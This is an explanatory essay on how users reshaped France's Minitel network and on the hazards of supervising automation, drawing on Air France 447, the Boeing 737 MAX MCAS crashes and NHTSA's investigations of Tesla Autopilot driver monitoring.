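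### An intruder in Strasbourg

The administration first tested Télétel with households in and around Vélizy, near Paris. In October 1981 it opened a message service to the 2,200 users there. Feenberg reports that the project team had wanted a way to collect comments, but users soon took the service over for general discussion. So officials had seen people chatting on the system a year before the episode that made messaging famous.

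In October 1982 the Strasbourg newspaper *Les Dernières Nouvelles d'Alsace* opened an information service called Gretel. An intruder found that its technical support function could send messages straight to other connected users' screens. In November Michel Landaret, who ran the newspaper's computers, and his deputy Pierre Ripoll built a program that let all users do the same. Resendem calls this the "official version" but doesn't give another.

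Accounts of the owners' reaction differ. Feenberg's paper describes their resistance as feeble and perhaps feigned. *From the Information Age to the Communication Age*, Feenberg's shorter retelling, says they were furious at first but relented because the telephone company paid them for every minute of connection. The dates make this doubtful, since the Kiosque opened more than a year later, and in December 1982 the administration was still only considering it. The newspaper may have hoped for such payments or liked the attention. The money does explain why other firms copied the idea once the Kiosque was running.

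Their services, with names such as Désiropolis and Sextel, became known as *messageries roses*, or "pink" messaging. New arrivals chose a pseudonym and wrote a short description of themselves. They could then read the descriptions of everyone else connected and pick somebody to talk to. People coped with the bad keyboard by inventing abbreviations and slang.

The firms had an incentive to keep callers connected. They employed *animatrices*, often young men posing as women, to prolong conversations, and gave them software for handling several callers at once. Some firms also used programs that posed as people and invited users to another chat room. Julien Mailland and Kevin Driscoll describe these practices in IEEE Spectrum's *Minitel*, a short version of their history of the network. Users who believed they had found a new kind of social life might have been talking to an employee or a program.

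The number of terminals rose from 11,000 at the end of 1982 to 530,000 two years later, and to 1.2 million by the end of 1985. On 24 June 1985 the traffic brought down Transpac, and the network did not fully recover until July. Feenberg writes that people skipping from one messaging service to another caused the failure, which cut off banks and government agencies that used the same network. Hart instead writes that people came home from work and called leisure services at the same time, and those who couldn't get through kept redialling until the switches were overloaded. The administration added capacity, slowed the delivery of terminals and asked users to avoid the busiest hours.

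People also used Minitel messaging for purposes unrelated to sex. In 1986, students coordinated a national strike through the newspaper *Libération*'s messaging service, which quickly received 3,000 messages from around the country.

### How much of the traffic was messaging?

Reported figures vary widely, mainly because they are shares of different totals. The highest comes from a study that Thierry (2018) cites in *An Antique Land*, in a review of Mailland and Driscoll's book *Minitel: Welcome to the Internet*.

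| Period | Messaging's share | Of what | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| May and June 1986 | 70% | 1.7 million hours of connection | Thierry |
| 1987 | 40% | hours of home use | Feenberg |
| 1987 | almost half | consumer calls | OECD |
| 1988 | 19% | all traffic | OECD |
| 1988 | 34.6% | consumer traffic without the directory | OECD |
| 1992 | 15.2% | all traffic | OECD |
| 1992 | 26.9% | consumer traffic without the directory | OECD |

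The 70 percent probably applies to only part of the network, because Hart puts total use at 13 million hours in the first half of 1986, or more than two million a month. Feenberg describes his 40 percent as a share of revenue in his shorter account, but the paper, which cites a survey of home use, gives it as a share of hours.

Hart gives very different figures for 1985, with banking and financial data making up about 40 percent of traffic and news another 20 percent. Most of his data came from a sales meeting of the terminal maker Alcatel, where the speakers may not have wanted to say much about chat. His figures are hard to reconcile with the later ones, but they are a reminder that plenty of people used Télétel much as the planners had hoped.

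The directory was also widely used. In 1988, 85 percent of Minitel users had consulted it in the previous month, and by 1992 they spent more time on it than on messaging. Feenberg is right that users made relatively little use of many of the information services in the early years. But although messaging outgrew the planned uses for a few years, it did not replace them.

### What left room for it

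Free terminals gave French users more people to chat with. Users of Prestel, the earlier British system, had to buy an expensive decoder for their television. Prestel had only 76,000 subscribers after five years, while Télétel had 110,000 terminals by the end of 1983, the year it began opening to the public.

Free terminals helped Gretel only because services did not have to run on the state's own computers. In France, a provider could connect almost any machine that followed the published rules, and the OECD puts the cost of starting a service at as little as 100,000 francs. Prestel's content, by contrast, was stored on a Post Office mainframe, and Germany's BTX had a similar arrangement. The Source, an early American service, ran from a single computer centre in Virginia.

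Smaller design choices also helped. The designers considered labelling the function keys "City" and "Street" for the directory, but settled on general names such as "Next Screen" and "Back". This meant messaging programs could make some use of the keys, although they were poorly suited to messaging. To avoid putting people off, the designers also made the Minitel look like an accessory to the telephone, which people already used to talk to each other.

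No one can say how much each decision mattered, because France made them all at once and no other country tried them separately. The OECD also stresses funding. The administration had a monopoly and could subsidise Minitel from telephone bills, whereas the American services Viewtron and Gateway had to attract advertisers and closed after about two years of low use. Prodigy, a service run by IBM and the retailer Sears, had 900,000 American subscribers by 1991. Feenberg cites it to show that demand for such services was not peculiar to France, but it also weakens any claim that a mass service needed free terminals.

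ARPANET, the American research network that preceded the Internet, also came to carry messages, although its builders mainly wanted researchers to be able to use distant computers. In 1971 Ray Tomlinson, an engineer at the firm that built the network's switching machines, created its email by combining a program for leaving messages on one computer with another for copying files between computers. He could do this because he had a host computer to program, and colleagues at other sites could install the result. Minitel users couldn't program their terminals or add anything to the network. The intruder in Strasbourg found a new use for somebody else's host, and that use lasted because the host's owners adopted it.

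An operator's pricing also affects which new uses it will tolerate. In 1909 an American telephone company official complained that customers who paid a flat rent were using their telephones more for social conversation than for business or household needs. Each extra conversation used the company's lines without adding revenue, whereas social conversation on Minitel brought in money by the minute.

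### Steering, or permission?

Feenberg concludes that "ordinary people overrode the intentions of planners and designers". There is strong evidence that they changed Minitel's purpose. Early official documents hardly mention messaging, yet within a few years posters for chat services covered the walls of Paris. But a mixed group brought about the change: an intruder, two newspaper employees, small software firms, paid *animatrices* and the public. Most subscribers contributed time and money and had little to do with the design.

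Mailland and Driscoll give the state a larger part. They describe Minitel as a public platform for private innovation, on which hosts could not connect directly to one another and each needed state approval. At first only established publishers could use the Kiosque. Other entrepreneurs got round this by printing fake newspapers, known as the "ghost press", or by buying access from someone who already had it. According to IEEE Spectrum, the administration was usually happy to connect them and take its third of the revenue. Unlike Ford, which had threatened dealers who converted its cars, the French administration earned money from the conversion.

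Much of what looks like defiance therefore had official permission, though the permission often came afterwards. By 1986 the administration had dropped the licence requirement too. Thierry adds that officials repeatedly refused requests to control content, because they wanted to keep the network neutral and private conversations confidential. A provider that lost its connection could also challenge the decision in court, which customers of the private American networks generally could not do.

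The state could also discourage messaging. By 1987 the pink services had become a political embarrassment. Within a year, monthly calls to 3615 numbers fell from 70.6 million to 52 million, partly because companies barred these numbers on office terminals. The telecommunications minister, Gérard Longuet, called it immoral to spend billions of public money so that a few chat services could get rich. The administration introduced a code of conduct, a committee for disputes over access numbers and different rates for different kinds of service, and aimed its advertising at businesses. Even so, messaging remained second only to the directory among consumer services.

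Users seem to have steered Minitel within limits that the state had set. The state's permission explains how messaging could spread so far, but not the demand for it, which officials had neither planned nor expected. Once messaging supplied a large part of the revenue, stopping it would have been expensive. Users had some influence over the administration because they were paying customers.

Users once changed the terminal itself. In late 1984 engineers added a feature that saved the last page a person had visited, so that they could resume an interrupted session. Newspapers, which competed with Minitel and had their own reasons to complain, warned of Big Brother. Users returned some 3,000 terminals, less than one percent of those in service. The protesters wanted a specific change to the design, and the administration soon made it by removing the feature.

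### What users could not change

Users changed what Télétel was for, and their spending changed which services firms built. The number of services grew from about 1,900 in 1985 to more than 12,000 in 1989. Feenberg credits revenue from messaging with also funding experiments in education, health and news. The French computer industry benefited less than the state had hoped, because many service providers chose American host computers.

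Feenberg writes that in practice users turned a system centred on host computers into one of "general horizontal interconnection". That was true socially, but the structure of the network stayed the same. Messages between people in neighbouring flats still travelled through a gateway and across Transpac to a host, and replies took the same route. Feenberg expected a universal mailbox service called Minicom to complete the change, but in 1998 the OECD still named the lack of email as Télétel's main weakness against the Internet. It suggested that this lack had protected the postal and telephone services from competition.

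Users also could not change how they paid. Charging by the minute had made the chat services possible, but it also gave every provider a reason to be slow. A railway timetable that displayed train times immediately earned less than one that made users go through five screens. In a 1994 France Télécom survey, 91 percent of respondents said lower rates would improve Minitel, and 82 percent said it should be faster. The terminal still had a black-and-white screen, and most models could not save anything.

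Unhappy users could do little about these points except leave. Use of the Kiosque services peaked in 1993 at about 90 million hours. Over the following years, people moved to home computers and the Internet, where they could send email and install their own programs.

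## Airliners: pilots who supervise the computer that flies

On a long flight, airline pilots work mostly by supervisory control. They enter a route, a height and a speed, and watch the computers hold them. Pilots can switch off the autopilot, but somebody then has to fly the aircraft. The autopilot can also disconnect on its own, usually because something has already gone wrong.

### Why automation makes the hard part harder

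*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explained why taking over from a machine is harder than it sounds. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote mainly about industrial plants but drew some examples from the flight deck. She described designers who think operators are unreliable and try to get rid of them. These designers automate what they can and leave people the tasks they don't know how to automate. The operator then has to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails.

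Taking over requires skill with the controls. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level with very few adjustments, and the output settles smoothly. A novice overshoots, and the output swings back and forth around the target. Physical skills fade without use, so an expert who has spent years watching an automatic plant may be a novice again. They will also be taking over during a fault, which calls for more skill than usual.

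Taking over also requires knowing how the process behaves. People learn this by controlling it and seeing the results, and they forget much of what they only heard in a classroom. Bainbridge reported a worry that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would not have. Operators also need to know what the process is currently doing. Those who ran plants by hand might arrive a quarter of an hour or more before their shift to get a feel for it, but someone who has to take over suddenly has no time for that.

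Watching the computer is no easier, because vigilance experiments have found that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. Designers therefore add alarms, but somebody still has to notice when an alarm fails. Managers can make operators keep a log, but people can write down numbers without taking them in. If a company installed the computer because it decides faster and better than a person, the operator can't check each decision as it happens and can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

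Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for part of each shift, or giving them time on a simulator. She did not think either would be enough, because a simulator can't reproduce faults that nobody has imagined. Written procedures can't cover those faults either, and she found it ironic to train people to follow instructions and then rely on their intelligence. Operators of the most successful automated systems may need the most training, since they get so little practice from real failures.

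Her paper draws on other people's studies, and she ran no experiment of her own. But her argument implies a prediction that when reliable automation stops, qualified people may fail at something that looks simple in hindsight.

### Air France 447, minute by minute

On the night of 31 May 2009, an Airbus A330 left Rio de Janeiro for Paris with 228 people on board. The BEA, France's accident investigation authority, reconstructed the flight from recorders that had lain on the seabed for almost two years (*Final Report on the accident on 1st June 2009*, 2012). All times are in UTC.

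The aircraft measured its speed with three Pitot probes, small tubes that face into the airflow. The faster the aircraft flies, the more the pressure in the tube exceeds that of the surrounding air. If ice crystals block the tube, this difference shrinks and the displayed speed drops sharply, even though the aircraft has not slowed down. The blockage usually clears within a minute or two.

The flight controls also depended on airspeed. On an A330, computers translate the pilot's sidestick movements into movements of the control surfaces, following rules called a control law. Under "normal law", the computers limit the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. If this angle is too steep, the wing stalls, losing much of its lift, and the pilot has to lower the nose to recover. If the speed readings disagree too much, the computers switch to an "alternate law" without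 this protection.

At about 2:02 the captain went to rest, having implicitly made the less experienced of the two remaining pilots his relief. This copilot was flying from the right-hand seat and had 807 hours on this type of aircraft. His colleague, who was monitoring from the captain's seat, had 4,479. At about 2:08 they turned 12 degrees left, probably to avoid bad weather, and then slowed down slightly.

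At 2:10:05, the autopilot disconnected, followed by the automatic control of engine thrust. The aircraft rolled to the right, reaching about eight degrees within two seconds. The copilot who was flying said "I have the controls" and moved his stick left and back. Over the next seconds he swung it from side to side, almost to its stops, and the aircraft rocked, much as a process oscillates when Bainbridge's novice operator controls it. He also raised the nose to as much as 11 degrees. The stall warning sounded briefly, twice.

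At 2:10:16 the monitoring copilot said, "We've lost the speeds." He read out fault messages in no clear order, then noticed the climb, which reached 7,000 feet a minute, and asked his colleague several times to descend. The copilot flying the plane lowered the nose somewhat, but not enough to stop the climb. At 2:10:36 the left-hand display showed a correct speed again, about 50 knots lower than before.

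At **2:10:51**, the stall warning started again and sounded for 54 seconds. The copilot who was flying selected full thrust and pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet, some 3,000 feet above its cruising level, then began to fall. Over about a minute, the horizontal stabiliser, the adjustable surface at the tail, moved from 3 to 13 degrees nose-up and stayed there.

At 2:11:37, the monitoring copilot took control, and his colleague took it back almost immediately without saying so. About five seconds later, the captain came into the cockpit. Soon the aircraft was falling at around 10,000 feet a minute, its wings were meeting the air at an angle of more than 40 degrees, and the stall warning had stopped. The copilots told the captain they had lost control and tried everything.

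At 2:12:02 the copilot flying said, "I have no more displays." About fifteen seconds later he pushed the nose down, and the speed readings and the stall warning returned. At 2:13:32 he said they were about to reach 10,000 feet. The ground proximity warning sounded at 2:14:17. The recordings ended at 2:14:28, when the aircraft hit the sea with its nose still 16 degrees up, killing everyone on board.

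The accident lasted four minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected. The left-hand display showed the wrong speed for 29 seconds, and the right-hand display for at most 61 seconds.

### What the crew could see

Nothing in the cockpit showed the pilots why the autopilot had disconnected. The flight control computers' check for blocked Pitot probes had worked, but the screen that lists faults showed only the consequences, such as the loss of automatic thrust and the change of control law. It also showed a maximum speed but no minimum, which may have made flying too fast seem the greater danger. The copilot who was flying later said he had the impression that they "have speed", and he tried to extend the speedbrakes.

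The flight director probably made matters worse. This aid draws two green crossbars on the pilot's main display to show where to point the aircraft. The bars disappeared when the airspeed readings differed and returned automatically when two of them matched. Before the failure, the bars had shown the pilots how to hold their altitude. When they returned, they indicated a steady climb, and only a small label showed the change. They still indicated a climb while the stall warning sounded. The BEA thinks the copilot probably followed the bars but cannot prove it.

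The stall warning was misleading deep in the stall. The computers were designed to discard angle-of-attack readings when the measured speed was below 60 knots, and the warning stopped if they had no valid reading. As a result, lowering the nose set the warning off and raising the nose stopped it. At least twice, the copilot responded to the warning by pulling back. No instrument displayed the angle of attack.

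The pilots couldn't easily see each other's hands, and one sidestick doesn't move with the other. It was dark and cloudy outside. Another alarm sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds before the long stall warning.

They did have correct information showing that the nose was too high, and the monitoring copilot noticed from the instruments that they were climbing. A simulation also suggests that without any input the aircraft would have rolled gradually to the left, with only small changes in pitch and altitude, so doing very little would have given them time. Airbus's procedure for unreliable speed readings also required little action. Pilots were supposed to switch off the automatic systems and then set a known pitch and thrust, but neither copilot called for the procedure.

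The BEA studied 13 other cases of lost or false airspeed on A330s and the similar A340s, and found no sign that any crew had carried out the procedure. The autopilot disconnected every time. Stall warnings sounded in nine cases, and crews who heard them tended to find them surprising or irrelevant. All 13 flights stayed within safe limits. It was common for crews to neglect the procedure and doubt the warning, but not to keep the nose up through a long stall warning. On a Brazilian A330 in 2003, both pilots also pulled up when the autopilot disconnected, but they pushed the nose down hard when the stall warnings came.

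Airline pilots have little room for the kind of improvisation that changed Minitel. They can't install a messaging program, and designers learn from their experience mostly through incident reports. Those reports had led Airbus and Air France to start replacing the probes. The first Air France aircraft received its new ones on 30 May 2009, the day before flight 447 took off. Crews had also repeatedly failed to use the procedure, but nobody had identified this as a risk because the earlier flights had ended safely.

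### Lost skills, or skills never learned?

Air France 447 fits Bainbridge's argument closely, but loss of skill is only part of the explanation, because the copilots had had little chance to learn the skills they needed. Neither had trained at high altitude in flying by hand or in the airspeed procedure. They had rehearsed the procedure in a simulator within the previous six months, but without the many messages they met over the Atlantic. Their stall exercises had also taken place at low altitude, where engines have power to spare, and they had known the warning was coming.

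The captain's experience did not prevent the crash either. He had almost 11,000 flying hours, including many on older aircraft, but he arrived after the stall had begun and had not seen what led to it. He had under three minutes to work out what was wrong, starting from instruments that his copilots no longer trusted. Bainbridge's plant operators faced a similar problem.

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, NASA psychologist Casner and his colleagues Geven, Recker and others (2014) tested how well pilots keep their skills. They had 16 airline pilots fly routine and unusual scenarios in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. Across three phases of flight, the pilots flew with the automatic systems on, then by hand with some of the aids, and by hand from the basic instruments alone. The researchers counted the share of tasks in which a pilot made at least one operationally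 significant error, and asked the pilots what they were thinking about as they flew.

The pilots could still scan their instruments and control the aircraft reasonably well, even when they said they seldom practised. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display (Werfelman, 2015, *Use It or Lose It*, a summary for the Flight Safety Foundation). Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was on also tended to do worse on these tasks, but this correlation can't show that mind-wandering caused the errors.

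These results support Bainbridge on thinking skills more than on handling. However, 16 pilots is a small sample, and they knew they were being assessed, so the experiment could not reproduce the shock of a real failure at night. *Flying the Needles* (2016), a larger study of German airline pilots by Haslbeck and Hoermann, was less reassuring about handling. In it, 126 pilots flew an approach by hand in a simulator, and recent practice predicted their precision better than total flying experience did.

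Surprise is harder to study, because a volunteer in a simulator expects something to happen. The BEA says it is normal for any crew to be startled in the first seconds. In its view, the safety model relied on pilots first stabilising the aircraft and then finding the right procedure. The crew of flight 447 failed to stabilise the aircraft, so they could not find the right procedure.

### Control contested: the Boeing 737 MAX

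On the A330, the computers stopped flying and the pilots had to take over an aircraft they didn't understand. In two Boeing 737 MAX accidents, the pilots were already flying by hand when software began to move the nose.

The 737 MAX's engines were larger than those of earlier 737s and mounted further forward, which changed how the aircraft handled at high angles of attack. Boeing added software called MCAS to compensate. When the angle of attack was too high, the flaps were up and the autopilot was off, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser to push the nose down. The aircraft carried two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time.

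On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX took off from Jakarta with a left angle-of-attack sensor that read about 21 degrees too high. Once the pilots had raised the flaps, the flight-control software MCAS pushed the nose down. The captain corrected it with the switch on his control column, but MCAS could start again five seconds after he released the switch, and the cycle repeated more than 20 times. The captain then handed control to the first officer, whose corrections were shorter, and the aircraft dived into the sea, killing all 189 people on board.

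The pilots had never heard of MCAS, because Boeing had left it out of their manual. The company reasoned that a crew would recognise a runaway stabiliser, whatever the cause, and use an existing checklist to cut off its electric motor. A different crew had done this in the same aircraft the evening before, with an off-duty pilot in the cockpit, and had landed safely. They didn't record in the technical log that they had cut off the motor, so the next crew lacked the information that would have helped them most.

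After the crash, Boeing and the American aviation regulator, the FAA, reminded pilots of the checklist. On 10 March 2019 MCAS activated on an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX shortly after take-off, again because of a false sensor reading. This crew did cut power to the motor. But the engines were still at take-off thrust, and at that speed the air pressed so hard on the tail that the pilots couldn't turn the hand wheel that moves the stabiliser. Later the motor had power again, MCAS pushed the nose down, and 157 people died. Ethiopian investigators blamed the software. American and French investigators agreed that it was at fault but thought the report should have said more about how the crew handled the speed.

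The American safety board, the NTSB, found a gap in Boeing's tests similar to the one in Air France's training. Boeing had measured how pilots reacted when the stabiliser moved by itself, but without the other warnings that a failed sensor would produce. In real flights, those warnings also took up the crew's attention.

The Lion Air captain knew what his aircraft was doing and repeatedly corrected it, but he didn't know the cause, and his corrections worked only while he kept making them. The Air France copilot had full control of his aircraft, which followed his inputs until the end. An off switch would have helped only on the Lion Air 737, and only if the crew had understood soon enough what they were switching off.

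This type of conflict has occurred on Airbus aircraft as well as Boeing's. In 2008 a fault in a Qantas A330's data system sent false angle-of-attack readings to the flight control computers, which twice pitched the nose down, injuring more than 100 people. The pilots landed safely in Western Australia.

### Safer all the same

Flying has become much safer during the decades in which airlines automated it. *Airline safety: Still getting better?* (Barnett and Reig Torra, 2024) estimates that the risk of dying fell from one in 350,000 passenger boardings between 1968 and 1977 to one in 13.7 million between 2018 and 2022, a period that includes both 737 MAX accidents. IATA, the airlines' trade body, counted seven fatal accidents in 40.6 million flights in 2024. A single year can look much worse than the trend, because one crash may kill hundreds of people.

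Automation deserves some of the credit for safer flying, but its exact share is unknown. Engines also became more reliable, forecasts and air traffic control improved, and airlines learned to share reports of near-accidents. Some of the most valuable devices, such as ground proximity warnings, alert pilots without flying the aircraft. Accident records are also incomplete evidence, because they leave out the accidents that autopilots prevented and those that pilots prevented after an autopilot failed.

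Bainbridge cited a study in which people controlled a single process better by hand but did better with an autopilot in a busy cockpit simulator. Her ironies concern the failures that remain after automation. Automation can make these failures rarer while operators become worse at handling them. Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues (2012), in *The ironies of automation... still going strong at 30?*, found that the same ironies persist in other complex technologies. Low accident rates are a good reason to keep autopilots, but they don't show that the people supervising them are well prepared to handle failures.

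Airlines and regulators have changed both the equipment and the training. Air France had replaced all the older Pitot probes on its A330s and A340s by 11 June 2009, ten days after the accident. That summer it gave pilots an extra simulator session on flying at high altitude in alternate law. From 2010, a captain going to rest had to designate a relief, who sat in the left seat and monitored. The BEA also asked regulators to review when the crossbars should reappear, whether pilots should have an angle-of-attack display, and how the stall warning behaves at very low measured speeds.

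Its most ambitious request was that training include surprise, because pilots who know the scenario cannot practise being startled. US airlines have had to train pilots in full stalls and unreliable airspeed since 2019. An instructor can vary the timing and the symptoms, but a pilot in a simulator still knows that something will probably go wrong.

Boeing changed MCAS before the 737 MAX returned to service in the United States in late 2020, after a 20-month grounding. MCAS now compares both sensors and stays off if they disagree by more than 5.5 degrees. It can act only once each time the angle of attack rises too high, and it can't move the stabiliser further than a pilot can counter with the control column. Pilots now learn about MCAS and practise in a simulator.

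Bainbridge's simplest suggestion, regular manual practice on the real system, has had a more limited revival. In 2013 the FAA encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand when conditions were suitable. That is practical on a clear approach to a quiet airport. In cruise, where Air France 447 got into trouble, aircraft may pass only 1,000 feet above or below one another, so the rules normally require automatic control of altitude. Pilots can therefore practise hand-flying at cruising altitude only in a simulator.

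## Driver assistance: a car feature used as if it were a driver

Like airline pilots in cruise, drivers who switch on partial automation watch a machine steer and have to be ready to take over. But the drivers have no special training and no colleague beside them. The crew of flight 447 had about four minutes to recover, while a driver usually has a few seconds.

### What the car does and what the driver still has to do

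A car with partial automation steers, brakes and accelerates by itself while a person supervises. This is Level 2 on a widely used scale from the engineering society SAE, which runs from Level 0 (no automation) to Level 5 (a car that can drive itself anywhere). The person must watch at all times at Level 2, but may stop watching under certain conditions from Level 3 upwards.

Tesla's Autopilot combines two features. Traffic-Aware Cruise Control holds a set speed and slows down for the vehicle in front, and Autosteer keeps the car in its lane. Full Self-Driving (FSD), a separate product, also makes turns and handles traffic lights on city streets. Despite its name, the version Tesla sells to drivers is also a Level 2 system.

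In its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-838* (2023), Tesla states that drivers must keep their hands on the wheel at all times, pay attention to the road, and steer or brake whenever safety requires it. The company designed Autosteer for highways without junctions, yet drivers could switch it on elsewhere.

Engineers can't measure attention directly, so they measure something that usually goes with it. For years Tesla relied on a torque sensor in the steering wheel, as Quartz explains. A hand on the wheel normally twists it a little. If the sensor detected no twist for a while, the car displayed a reminder, then gave stronger warnings and finally slowed down. But a driver can also tug at the wheel while reading a text message, and the sensor registers that as the same kind of twist.

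### Learning to nudge the wheel

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, worked with MIT's AgeLab to study how people respond to such reminders. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* describes 14 people new to partial automation who drove a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for a month. They covered more than 19,300 kilometres with Autopilot on and triggered 3,858 attention warnings, according to Malay Mail (2024), or about one every five kilometres. On average they responded in about three seconds, usually by nudging the wheel. Many quickly learned the interval between reminders. IIHS president David Harkey concluded that if people learn from a car that paying attention means nudging the wheel every few seconds, they will do exactly that.

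In a companion study, 29 volunteers drove a Volvo with a similar system, Pilot Assist, for a month. They were distracted for about 30 percent of the time they used it, and were much more likely to check their phones or eat than when driving unassisted. IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* reports that drivers in an earlier Volvo study were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement after a month with the system as at the start.

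The samples are small, and the researchers measured behaviour rather than crashes. Drivers may also switch the system on when the road is easy, and they might have looked away more on those stretches anyway, which weakens the comparison with unassisted driving. The change over a month is better evidence because it compares the same people before and after they grew comfortable with the system.

### Misuse by drivers, abuse by designers

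In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley distinguished four ways people relate to automation. "Use" means choosing to switch it on or off. "Misuse" means relying on it too much, which can lead people to stop monitoring it properly. "Disuse" is what Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues describe as under-use in *A Framework of Automation Use* (2001). "Abuse" means that designers and managers automate a function without enough regard for how this affects the people who have to work with it.

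A driver who turns on Autopilot on a motorway, keeps watching and turns it off at roadworks is using it. A driver who reads messages or falls asleep while it is on is misusing it. If the car brakes hard for an obstacle that isn't there, which owners call phantom braking, the driver may respond with disuse, giving up on the system for good and losing its help in the next traffic jam.

Whether Tesla's design counts as abuse is disputed. Parasuraman and Riley thought that abuse could promote misuse, so a driver's carelessness may have begun with a decision by the manufacturer. Tesla gave drivers mixed messages. It required constant supervision in its manual, but opened its 2016 promotional video with a caption stating that the person in the driver's seat was "only there for legal reasons". A Tesla engineer later testified that the company had mapped the route in advance and that the video showed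 abilities that customers' cars did not have.

Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, added to the confusion. Around the start of 2023, a Twitter user suggested that people with more than 10,000 miles of FSD driving shouldn't have to see reminders to hold the wheel. Musk agreed and promised an update, according to *NHTSA looking into Tesla's possible removal of FSD alerts for some drivers* (Bishop, 2023). Texting at the wheel is illegal in nearly every American state, but when someone asked Musk in December 2025 whether drivers could text while using FSD, he replied that they could, depending on the surrounding traffic.

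Some drivers used devices instead of nudging the wheel. In 2018 the road-safety regulator ordered a firm to stop selling a weight that clipped onto a Tesla's steering wheel and imitated a hand. More recently, owners have reportedly fooled the camera inside the car with plastic doll heads.

This is appropriation, but it differs from what farmers did with the Model T. A farmer who ran a saw from the car's back axle got a second machine and still had to stand next to it. Treating Autopilot as a chauffeur frees the driver's time by removing the supervision that the system needs to be safe, so it reduces the user's control. It also puts strangers at risk, which a car on blocks in a farmyard seldom did. This use is harder to call unplanned, too, because the manual forbade it while some of the marketing encouraged it.

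### What investigators found in 956 crashes

In August 2021 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) began investigating 11 crashes involving Teslas on Autopilot and stationary emergency vehicles. Over two years it reviewed 956 crashes in which Autopilot was allegedly on. It set aside 489 because the data were insufficient, another vehicle was at fault, Autopilot was off, or the crash had some unrelated cause. NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) divides the remaining 467 into three groups. In 211, the front of the Tesla struck something that an attentive driver could have avoided or at least hit less hard. In 145, the car lost its grip on a wet or slippery road. In 111, the driver had accidentally switched off Autosteer and the car left the road.

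Investigators used onboard video and data logs to work out how long each hazard had been visible. They could measure this for 109 of the frontal crashes, as NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) sets out:

| Time the hazard was visible before impact | Crashes |
|---|---|
| 10 seconds or more | 19 |
| 5 to 10 seconds | 40 |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 42 |
| Under 2 seconds | 8 |

At 110 kilometres an hour, a car covers about 150 metres in five seconds. Yet in 82 percent of the 135 crashes with data on the driver's response, the driver braked in the last second or not at all. In July 2023, for example, a Model Y on a Virginia highway hit the side of a lorry turning across its path. NHTSA inspected the scene and concluded that an attentive driver would have seen the lorry in time. The agency also found that drivers had crashed despite passing Tesla's own test of attention.

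Other crashes followed an accidental switch-off. Turning the wheel firmly enough cancelled Autosteer but left cruise control on, so a driver could believe the car was still steering when it was only holding its speed. NHTSA examined 55 of these crashes in detail, and 43 happened less than five seconds after the driver overrode the steering.

Other manufacturers' systems paused when the driver steered and then resumed by themselves. Autopilot resisted the driver's steering and then switched off, which NHTSA thought could discourage drivers from staying involved in the driving. Other manufacturers also chose more modest names, with words such as "assist" or "team". NHTSA called Tesla an industry outlier for combining weak monitoring of the driver's attention with a system that did so much and was so easy to switch on.

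None of this shows that drivers with Autopilot crash more often than drivers without it. To compare them, investigators would need a record of every crash and the distance driven. Tesla receives automatic reports mostly of crashes that set off an airbag or a similar device, and airbags inflate in only 18 percent of the crashes that American police record. Many of its rivals wait for customers to report a crash, so a simple count would make Tesla look worse than it is. NHTSA instead examined how the crashes happened. It has strong evidence that many were avoidable, but that evidence doesn't show how many other crashes Autopilot may have prevented.

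### A recall by software update

On 12 December 2023 Tesla recalled 2,031,220 cars, though it said it disagreed with NHTSA's analysis. It sent the fix to the cars over the air. The update enlarged the warnings in some models, added checks on the driver and suspended Autopilot for a week for people who repeatedly ignored the warnings. It also offered a setting that switched off the cruise control as well as the automatic steering when the driver accidentally turned the wheel, so that the car would slow noticeably.

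Four months later NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the fix worked. NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) lists 20 crashes of cars that already had the update, across all three groups. When the agency's testers covered the cabin camera, they found no difference between the old and new software in when the warnings began. The setting for accidental switch-offs was off by default on cars already sold, and drivers could change it while driving.

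By January 2026, 2,007,492 cars, or almost 99 percent, had the update, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). That is a high delivery rate, but it doesn't measure whether drivers pay more attention, and 20 crashes can't settle that either unless we know how far the updated cars had driven. The inquiry appears to still be open.

### The driver or the design?

On 25 April 2019 George McGee was driving his Model S through Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through a junction at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked Chevrolet. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. McGee later testified that he had trusted the technology too much.

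In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33 percent responsible and ordered it to pay about $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages. WSHB, a law firm that represents defendants, calls the verdict the first in the United States to hold Tesla liable for a death tied directly to Autopilot's operation.

Tesla has serious arguments in its defense. In 2022 NHTSA stated that every car on sale needed a human in control at all times and that all state laws held the driver responsible, as Fortune (2022) reported. McGee had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the automatic braking, and the jury assigned him most of the blame. Unlike the Lion Air captain, he wasn't fighting software he had never heard of, and he could have taken over at any moment by looking up and braking. A manufacturers' association argues that the verdict punishes car makers for failing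 to prevent recklessness (Kang, 2026, *Biz Group Urges 11th Circ. To Toss $243M Tesla Crash Verdict*). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) objects to a legal duty to fit features that are not standard in the industry. Tesla could also point out that weak monitoring was common, since IIHS rated the safeguards of 11 out of 14 partial automation systems as poor in March 2024.

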